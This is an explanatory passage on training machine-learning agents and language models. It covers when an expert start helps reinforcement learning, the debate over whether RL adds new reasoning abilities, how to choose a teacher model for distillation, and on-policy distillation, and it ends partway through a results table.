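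At 1,000 simulated attempts per second, an agent choosing at random would need about 35 years to succeed once, and until then RL has nothing to reinforce. A clone that makes each choice correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts, which is poor as a final result but a good starting point for RL.

*Self-Imitation Learning from Demonstrations* (Pshikhachev, Egorov and Ivanov, 2022) uses a test with similar odds. The learner starts in the top left corner of a 40 by 40 grid, and each move takes it diagonally down to the left or right. It gets a large reward in the bottom right corner, which it can reach only by going right every time. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so standard RL learns to go left, away from the reward, and never reaches it.

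StarCraft II, a strategy game, presents this problem on a much larger scale. A player has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and one who acts at random hardly ever builds an army, so an agent can learn little about strategy from the result of a game between two such players. Cloning 971,000 recorded human games made DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) better than 84% of ranked players, and RL then raised that to 99.8%. A version trained without human data ended up far weaker than the clone.

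OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022) used human play to train a starting agent for RL in Minecraft, where even a skilled player needs more than 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe. Contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. A network trained on these recordings learned to infer a player's actions from video alone, and then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video for behaviour cloning. After RL training, the cloned agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent trained with RL from an untrained network earned almost no reward, even though it was also rewarded for the simpler items needed to make the pickaxe.

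But Dreamer, a later RL program by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. It had a simpler set of actions, with single commands for crafting, and received a reward for each of 12 milestones. Such changes can help a learner as much as an expert can. If the 20-choice task gave a reward after every five correct choices, an agent choosing at random would complete each stage about once in 1,000 attempts.

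### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing abilities more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving each model many attempts at every problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 estimates the share the model can solve at all.

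The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, so with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 2% to 45% while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems:

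| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, accuracy rose mostly in the first 150 steps and pass@256 fell mostly afterwards, so stopping early would have kept most of the accuracy gain and avoided most of the loss in pass@256.

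In another comparison, the base model (the model before RL) solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses, because it gets many attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. Programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, showed the same pattern as mathematics.

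They attribute the result to the size of the space that a language model explores. Almost any text that departs far from what the model learned in pretraining is nonsense and earns no reward, so RL mostly reinforces solutions that were already fairly likely. Pretraining therefore makes RL possible but also limits what it can find. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts. This suggests that expert data can raise the limit on what RL can then achieve.

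### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Several researchers disagree with Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reports that after more than 2,000 steps of RL, a model could solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the result doesn't show what RL can do without an expert.

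*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can create new abilities by improving the steps that make up a solution. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so the problem would almost certainly appear unsolvable in a test with 256 attempts. If RL on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem 35% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but the complete solution is new for practical purposes. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about what counts as a new ability.

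Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that ordinary RL has a limit, and trace it to problems on which every attempt fails. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these studies, scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}}$$

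If all the rewards are zero, every $A_i$ is zero (a small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero), and the problem contributes nothing to training. With eight attempts and a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, ran RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, also found that teacher solutions let RL train a weak model on problems where RL on the model's own attempts failed. Neither result contradicts Yue and colleagues, because the new material came from a teacher.

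An experiment shows that RL can raise a model's accuracy by changing only a few of its choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the RL model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

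These results don't fit the simplest form of the view that RL only strengthens existing preferences. A sampling method designed to favour the base model's more likely solutions gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Using the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement gave an accuracy of only 14.7%, so the RL model's choices there were better, not just less random. But the experiment also supports the finding that RL narrows what a model can solve, because with 256 attempts the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. The hybrid needs both models at every step, so it is a research tool and not a low-compute replacement for either.

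*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved. It suggests that RL mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's ability.

### A result no human had

A model that starts from human text can go beyond what humans know. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially in $n$ (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in $n$. An internal Claude model found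 the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, and a computer has checked the proof. OpenAI independently reported a similar result from one of its models at about the same time.

No demonstration could have contained this algorithm, so human data did not limit the model to human knowledge. The case does not settle the dispute about RL, because Anthropic's provenance statement does not describe how the model was trained. The model also wrote 14 million tokens, as much as 1,700 maximum-length answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so its long search during use may have contributed as much as any stage of training.

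### What separates the cases

How rarely the learner earns a reward matters most at the start of training. Every game of Go has a winner, so even random play produces a training signal, and R1-Zero could already solve about one AIME problem in six when its training began. An engineer can measure the success rate before training by running the unguided learner. If 1,000 attempts bring no success, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, about 98% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, and most of the computing would be wasted. The engineer then needs an expert, easier versions of the task, or rewards for partial progress.

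Learning from scratch is more practical when attempts are quick. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, whereas a robot making one attempt per minute would need more than nine years to make as many. Quick attempts also allow longer comparisons, which matter because an expert start usually looks better early on. In Go, the network trained on human games was ahead at first, so a pilot run of a few hours would have made the weaker method look better.

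A learner also needs a reward that covers what people want from it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a program loses nothing by abandoning human style. R1-Zero's reward checked answers but not readability, so worked examples were used to teach readability. If the reward can be exploited, staying close to the expert may prevent worse behaviour, even if the learner earns less reward.

An expert start is less likely to limit a learner if the expert's influence fades during training. OpenAI penalised its Minecraft agent for departing from the cloned policy but reduced the penalty over time, as in the schedules used in robotics. AlphaStar kept a similar penalty throughout RL, so its results don't show how well it could have played without one. Staying close to the starting policy does not necessarily preserve variety. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from the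 base model, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 fell sharply.

Pshikhachev and colleagues make the influence fade without a schedule. They keep demonstrations in the replay memory and weight each recorded action by how far the return that followed exceeds the learner's own estimate for that state:

$$\text{weight} = \max(R - V(s),\, 0)$$

A demonstration that earned 60 points has a weight of 40 when the learner's expected score is 20, and no weight once the expected score reaches 60. In the grid task, the method worked even when the one good demonstration was mixed with up to 99 that only went left. But it can ignore useful partial successes, such as a demonstration that stacks two of three blocks and earns nothing.

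If a learner's return levels off near the expert's while an imitation term is still active, the term may be holding it back. An engineer can check by continuing training from the same checkpoint with and without the term. If the return rises only without it, imitating the expert is limiting the learner. If both runs stay level, the cause is more likely poor exploration, a weak network or a task with little left to gain.

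## Choosing a teacher for a language model

A language model can learn to solve harder problems through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's worked solutions. A smaller or less accurate teacher sometimes produces a better student than the most accurate model available does.

### The capacity gap

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students to match the predictions of teachers of varying quality, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which improving the teacher made the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

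Their formula for the student's loss on ordinary text has two parts:

$$\text{student's loss} = \text{teacher's loss} + \text{imitation shortfall}$$

A better teacher lowers the first part but raises the second, because its predictions are harder to match. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and a larger student has half the shortfall of a small one:

| Teacher's loss | Small student's shortfall | Small student's loss | Larger student's shortfall | Larger student's loss |
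|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 2.55 |
| 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The middle teacher is best for the small student, and the strongest teacher is best for the larger one. More training data also reduces the shortfall, so the best teacher depends on how much data the student trains on as well as its size.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, not simply on its size, because teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students. The ability to learn includes both what the student can represent (realizability again) and how well training can find it.

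Their students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, so the turning point may be different in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses only the teacher's text.

### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared teachers for SFT. Eleven teachers solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers fine-tuned each of five students on each teacher's solutions. They did this three times, with new solutions each time. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for six of the teachers and four of the students. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

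| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Tokens per solution | Qwen-3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1% | 12,078 | 77.1% | 28.1% | 55.8% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2% | 12,571 | 71.8% | 22.0% | 53.4% | 26.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3% | 2,552 | 66.7% | 15.2% | 47.9% | 22.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 9,070 | 77.4% | 27.1% | 61.2% | 33.0% |
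| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0% | 10,993 | 68.8% | 22.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3% | 13,146 | 76.8% | 28.2% | 61.9% | 33.3% |

Neither a teacher's size nor its accuracy reliably predicted how well its students did. On average, the rank correlation with the students' results was 0.01 for size and 0.23 for accuracy. The 671B teacher produced a worse student than QwQ-32B in four of the five cases, and the 235B teacher did so in all five. Magistral-Small is 17 points less accurate than GPT-OSS-120B but was the better teacher for every student.

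The best teacher does not always come from the student's own model family. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was the 4B Qwen model. Yang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar reasoning patterns are harder for students to learn, and they point to the terse phrasing of the GPT-OSS models. When the 20B version wrote "Check no extra trick" in one solution, a 7B student assigned higher probability to 1,413 other tokens than to "trick".

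### Scoring solutions before training

A useful solution should contain something the student would not have written, but nothing so strange that the student cannot build on what it knows. Yang and colleagues measure this balance with the rank-surprisal ratio:

1. Give the student the problem and the teacher's solution, and record the probability it assigns to each token of the solution, given the text before it.
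2. Compute each token's surprisal, which is the usual cloning loss, $-\log p$.
3. Compute each token's rank, which is 1 for the student's likeliest token, 2 for the next, and so on. Count any rank above 100 as 100.
4. Divide the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprisals. A lower ratio is better.

Here are three imaginary solutions of three tokens each:

| Solution | Probabilities | Ranks | Sum of ranks | Sum of surprisals | Ratio |
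|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90%, 80%, 95% | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 7.9 |
| New but plausible | 40%, 15%, 30% | 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 4.02 | 1.5 |
| Strange | 20%, 0.1%, 1% | 2, 60, 12 | 74 | 13.1 | 5.6 |

The familiar solution scores badly because the student has almost nothing to learn from it. The strange one is much more surprising, but its tokens are far down the student's list. Step 4 divides the sums because an average of each token's ratio would be unstable. A token with a probability of 99.9% has a ratio of about 1,000 and would dominate the average.

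Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with student accuracy averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal alone. Scoring 5,000 solutions with a 7B student takes under an hour on one GPU, while fine-tuning that student takes about seven hours on eight GPUs.

The ratio may reflect the individual student less than the term "data-student suitability" implies. When Yang and colleagues used the 14B student to score solutions for all five students, the correlation fell only to 0.79. Lowering the cap on ranks from 100 to 50 also reduced the correlation, to 0.70.

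As a practical test, they scored 200 solutions from each of six teachers and chose the teacher with the lowest ratio. For all five students, that was Qwen-3-30B-Thinking. It was the best teacher for three of them and within two points of the best for the other two. For the 14B student, its ratio was 2.915 and DeepSeek-R1's was 2.916, so the ratio is better at ruling out poor teachers than at separating good ones.

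The ratio can also be used to choose individual solutions. Picking the solution with the lowest ratio from the 33 for each problem gave better results than the best single teacher for four of the five students. Using 55,000 solutions, one per problem from every teacher, worked much better for Llama-3.1-8B (41.5% against 28.5%) but worse for Qwen-3-14B (72.7% against 78.6%).

Other methods favour text that is already likely under the student model. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), each candidate teacher rephrases some sample problems instead of generating full solutions, and the engineer picks the teacher whose wording gives the student the lowest loss. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) has the teacher propose several continuations at each stage of a solution and keeps the one that is most predictable for the student. *Capacity-Dependent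 Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) found that likely text often makes training faster and steadier, but that unlikely text can become more useful when training lasts longer. A short pilot may therefore favour the wrong data for a long run.

### When the untrained student is better

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated a capacity-gap experiment by Yuetai Li and colleagues and also reported the students' accuracy before training. Supervised fine-tuning made most students worse on five mathematics benchmarks, so the original experiment had largely compared how much each teacher harmed the students. Li and colleagues had also proposed mixing two teachers' solutions as a remedy, but much of the apparent benefit came from making only a tenth as many parameter updates, which did less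 damage.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks on which students had more to gain. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, and the teachers' average accuracy on them was more than 30 percentage points above the students'. They compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one, and a 32B teacher that reasons briefly with another 32B model, QwQ-32B-Preview, that reasons at length. The table shows average accuracy over the 15 tasks. The scores from before training cover all the examples, and the others cover only held-out ones.

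| Student | Untrained | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short-reasoning teacher | Long-reasoning teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23% | 49.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 48.7% |
| 1.5B | 35% | 67.2% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 68.5% |
| 3B | 48% | 74.6% | 76.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| 7B | 67% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

On these tasks, whether a student was fine-tuned mattered far more than which teacher it learned from. In the first pair, only the smallest student did better with the weaker teacher, which suggests a modest capacity gap. The second pair showed the opposite pattern, as the smallest student gained the most from long reasoning. Most results come from single training runs with about 100 test questions per task, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

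With the 14B and 72B teachers, the gap appeared in 8 of the 11 individual tasks where SFT reliably helped, compared with 2 of 10 for the other pair. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not dispute the gap, but argue that a stronger teacher's benefits outweigh it when the teachers differ greatly in accuracy.

The clearest example is a task that requires closing a sequence of brackets correctly. The 72B teacher's accuracy was 61% and the 14B teacher's was 32%. Over three training runs, a 1.5B student averaged 49.7% after learning from the larger teacher and 13.0% after learning from the smaller one.

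Most of this advantage came from the number of solutions. The 72B teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the 14B teacher 49. When the students were trained only on the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the average difference between them shrank from 18.5 points to 3.25. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the 72B teacher's students had been ahead by 0.5 points, but with this restriction the 14B teacher's students were ahead by 1.4. With equal data, the stronger teacher's solutions were no easier to learn from, and perhaps slightly harder.

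### Why the advice differs

The amount of data explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Yang and colleagues trained on 5,000 solutions from every teacher, right or wrong, so a more accurate teacher did not supply more data. Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only correct solutions and had at most 150 training problems per task, so data was scarce and a more accurate teacher supplied more of it.

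The students were also at different stages of training. Yang and colleagues used base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. They reported no scores for these models before SFT, so their results rank the teachers but don't show whether the worst ones helped at all. Kajitsuka and colleagues used instruction-tuned students, which were already good enough at mathematical reasoning that further SFT could make them worse.

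Yang and colleagues compared eleven teachers from several model families, whereas the main experiments by Kajitsuka and colleagues compared teachers two at a time, all from the Qwen developers. Teachers from one family tend to differ less in style. Kajitsuka and colleagues also tried a pair of Google's Gemma-2 models, and the larger one was at least as good a teacher on four of five tasks, but those two models also belong to the same family.

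Much of the evidence is compatible with Kajitsuka and colleagues' advice to prefer the more accurate teacher. DeepSeek-R1 is only six points more accurate than QwQ-32B, and the advice concerns larger differences. GPT-OSS-120B's poor results are harder to reconcile with the advice, because it is 17 points more accurate than Magistral-Small. The advice is probably safest when the candidate teachers reason in similar ways.

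### Equal accuracy, shorter reasoning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, compared two versions of an 8B teacher, one of which had extra training with a penalty for long answers. The two were almost equally accurate on ten mathematics benchmarks (58.98% for the ordinary version and 58.92% for the brief one), but the ordinary version averaged 5,036 tokens per answer and the brief one 4,356. A 4B student that started at 46.33% reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher. With the brief teacher it reached 56.88%, slightly less than the 57.40% from RL with no teacher.

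In this experiment, the student wrote its own solutions instead of learning by SFT, and the teacher's probabilities determined how strongly training reinforced each token of the successful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a teacher that writes short solutions favours skipping steps that a smaller model still needs. SFT may well have the same problem, since the student would copy the shortened solutions directly.

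Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For four of their five students, the three teachers with the shortest solutions were also the three worst. But length alone is not the best way to choose solutions. The 14B student scored 71.4% when they picked the longest available solution to each problem, and 78.6% when they picked the one with the lowest rank-surprisal ratio.

### A selection procedure

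1. Measure the untrained student on held-out problems, with a few worked examples in the prompt and the answer length it will have in use. Measure the candidate teachers on the same problems. A teacher lead of more than 30 points is a promising sign. Kajitsuka and colleagues found SFT unreliable on three tasks with leads of 20 to 30 points. On one of them, counting objects, a 7B student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%.
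2. Shortlist three to six teachers, including the most accurate, a mid-sized one and one from the student's model family. Avoid models trained to be brief.
3. Have each teacher solve the same 200 problems. Record how many it gets right, the average length and the rank-surprisal ratio.
4. Fine-tune the student on about 1,000 solutions from each of the two or three most promising teachers, with the same number of updates. Compare the results with the untrained student. Judge them by correct answers, because a student can copy a teacher's style without its accuracy.
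5. Generate the full training set with the winner.

Filtering for correctness is a sensible default, but it may not help much. When Yang and colleagues discarded incorrect solutions wherever a correct one was available, average accuracy fell from 51.3% to 50.7%. If problems are scarce, it is better to sample the teacher again on the problems it got wrong than to drop them. Keeping only the problems that every candidate teacher solved is a mistake outside a controlled experiment. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the student models' scores by between 1.8 and 3.6 points on average.

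| Pilot result | What to do |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuned student beats the untrained one | Try fewer updates or harder problems; otherwise leave SFT out |
| One teacher supplies at least 1.3 times as many correct solutions, and data is scarce | Prefer that teacher, unless its ratio is much worse |
| Teachers are about equally accurate | Prefer the lowest ratio |
| The ratios are nearly equal | Let the fine-tuned students decide, with several training runs each |
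| The most accurate teacher produces a worse student | Use the weaker teacher, and repeat the test if the student or the amount of data grows |
| Several teachers do well | Try choosing the best solution to each problem, and compare this with training on all of them |

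## Letting a teacher grade a language model's own attempts

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions leads to distribution mismatch because the student never practices continuing after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This applies the idea behind DAgger to language models, though in DAgger the expert supplies corrected actions rather than scores.

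### The procedure

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt. The program records the probability $S$ that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the same prompt and answer. The program records the probability $T$ that the teacher would have given to each of those tokens.
3. Each token gets a reward of $\log(T/S)$.
4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.
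5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If the student chose a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave 0.05, the reward is $\log 0.1 = -2.3$. If the student gave the token 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the reward is $\log 3 = +1.1$.

If these are two of three options at the same position, and the student gives the third a probability of 0.3 while the teacher gives it 0.35, the third option's reward is +0.15. The average reward, weighted by how often the student picks each option, is −0.89, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. The average reward at a position can therefore never be above zero, and it reaches zero only when the two models give every option the same probability.

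Ordinary RL gives one number for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from an AI company, gives an example of how per-token scores help. The student must say how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, and it treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher gives the largest penalties to the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The final answer is wrong but gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

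The method also takes little compute per answer, because the large teacher only reads the answer, in a single pass, while the small student does the slower work of writing it. The answers don't have to be complete. But the engineer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models should divide text into the same tokens. If they don't, as *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, the student can lose reward for correct text that the teacher would have split differently.

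### How much it saves

The best-known evidence comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team fine-tuned a small model on teachers' answers, then compared two ways to continue training it. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teachers' answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| SFT, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
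| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation also raised pass@64. But the 1,800 hours cover only the student's training. The teacher had gone through its own RL, so the saving depends on already having a good teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter base model. SFT on 400,000 solutions brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimated that SFT alone would need about 2 million solutions to get that far. Its figures for the saving depend on what the count includes:

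| What the count includes | Saving |
|---|---|
| Computation, with the SFT solutions already available | 9-fold |
| The same, in GPU hours | About 18-fold |
| Computation, including the teacher's work in writing the SFT solutions | About 30-fold |

The lab extrapolated the 2-million-solution baseline from a trend rather than running it. The savings cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. If the shared first stage is added to both sides of the comparison, using the lab's figures, the 9-fold saving falls to about 3.4-fold and the 30-fold saving to about 4.4-fold.

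In another experiment, the lab trained a base model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. According to the lab, RL uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and a student can learn the finished strategy without repeating the search. This method can't replace the original RL run, which has to find the strategy first.

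### Use in 2026 models

By mid-2026, on-policy distillation was a common stage in training leading open models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained this way. The teachers are usually no larger than the student. A company takes several copies of one model, trains each with RL in a different field, such as mathematics or programming, and then distils them into a single student. Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers.

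This solves a problem with training in stages, where skills from one stage tend to decay during the next. GLM-5's developers handled the same problem with a final round of distillation from earlier checkpoints. In a third variant, which the company Cursor used for its programming model Composer 2.5, the teacher is the same model with a written hint in its prompt.

### Teaching itself from a demonstration

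The hint can also be an expert's demonstration. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of demonstrations for on-policy training. For each prompt, the student writes an answer without help. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, is given the expert's answer in its prompt and asked to respond in its own way. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token the student wrote. The method needs neither a reward nor a larger model.

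This method works only if seeing the demonstration makes the model much better without making it write very differently. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on a task where a 7-billion-parameter model chooses the right software tool for a request. The model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and 100% with one. They read 50 of the solutions it wrote with a demonstration and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the model was not just copying the answer.

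The KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far a model has moved, was 0.68 nats (natural-log units) for the model with a demonstration in its prompt and 1.26 nats for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT. The self-teacher therefore gave the student a nearby target that was still correct.

The students generally did better than those trained by SFT. One test used articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had never seen. After training with the teacher, the model answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that required combining the facts, the scores were 98% and 80%.

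The difference was larger when the demonstrations contained only final answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model trained to reason at length, initially scored 31.2% on medical questions. SFT on these demonstrations lowered the score to 23.5% and shortened the model's reasoning by 29%, because the loss penalised every step that the demonstrations left out. Self-distillation raised the score to 43.7% and preserved most of the reasoning.

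Because the model has to write its own attempts, training takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. The model also has to be good at learning from an example in its prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Some students began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although their prompts included no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

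### Forgetting

Training a model on something new often damages what it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab measured it while teaching a model the contents of internal company documents:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| SFT on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| SFT on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
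| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the teacher was the model from the first row, and the prompts were unrelated to the documents. The student recovered most of its lost ability and kept the new knowledge. No mixture of documents and chat preserved the original instruction-following score during SFT.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reported that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference to the training data rather than the details of the algorithm, because a very simple RL algorithm preserved old skills as well as the more elaborate GRPO did. Fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to prevent it.

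Thinking Machines Lab also found that a model can forget when trained on its own answers. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour by chance, so the first update changes the model a little, and the remaining answers then come from an earlier version of it. On-policy distillation avoids this drift because the current model generates the answers and the teacher stays fixed.

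Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation results support the same conclusion. When they trained one model on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. A student trained on text from the same demonstration-guided teacher, instead of on its own text, did better than with SFT but worse than with the on-policy method.

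Other evidence is less favourable. Piskorz and colleagues, whose students did about equally well on either kind of text under forward KL, found that training on its own text helped a student generalise to harder arithmetic puzzles. That advantage did not reliably last through a later round of RL. On-policy distillation can also cause forgetting. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) distilled a small model on mathematics, and its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 34.2% to 28.0%. Engineers should therefore test old skills during training even when all the data are on-policy.

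### Text the teacher would not write

Text that is on-policy for the student is off-policy for the teacher. *O$^2$PD* (2026) measures the effect of this mismatch using a teacher that solves 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems and a student that solves 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it continued from an opening written by the student, and longer openings lowered it further. The student did better when it continued from the teacher's openings.

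A teacher in this position may help the student continue an error instead of correcting it. If the student writes that 7 × 8 is 54, the teacher penalizes the token "54", but every later step that correctly uses 54 looks reasonable. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) tests an extreme case by training only on problems that the student gets wrong. Accuracy on new problems fell even as the KL divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. Unlike the students in earlier experiments where the method worked, this one was already capable and had no SFT first. A falling distillation loss therefore doesn't prove that the student is improving, and detecting this failure required measuring accuracy on held-out problems.

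The problem is worse in long tasks. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) follows a model through simulated customer-service conversations. As each turn went on, the teacher gave the student's tokens higher and higher probabilities, until its scores hardly distinguished correct continuations from incorrect ones.

The simplest remedy is to use only the beginning of each answer. In *O$^2$PD*, training on the first 20% of each answer also brought the student and teacher closer together on the remaining 80%. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the whole answer when the student succeeds and only the opening when it fails. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses RL before distillation to train the teacher to complete answers the student has started.

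An engineer can measure the problem before training by cutting off a hundred of the student's answers at a quarter, half and three-quarters of their length, having the teacher finish them, and checking the results. If the teacher is no more accurate than the student when continuing from the halfway point, its scores after that point are probably not worth using.

### Rewards that disagree with the result

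The sum of the token rewards is positive if the teacher gives the whole answer a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it gives a lower one. A wrong answer can have a positive total. Suppose the incorrect token "54" gets a reward of −5 and each of the next 1,000 tokens gets +0.01. The total is +5, although the only important step was wrong. A right answer can have a negative total if the student used a method that the teacher rarely uses.

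Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) remove both kinds of conflict in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*. Their reward-aligned method checks each final answer. It keeps right answers with a total of zero or more and wrong answers with a total of zero or less, and discards the rest. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | Ordinary on-policy distillation | Reward-aligned |
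|---|---|---|---|
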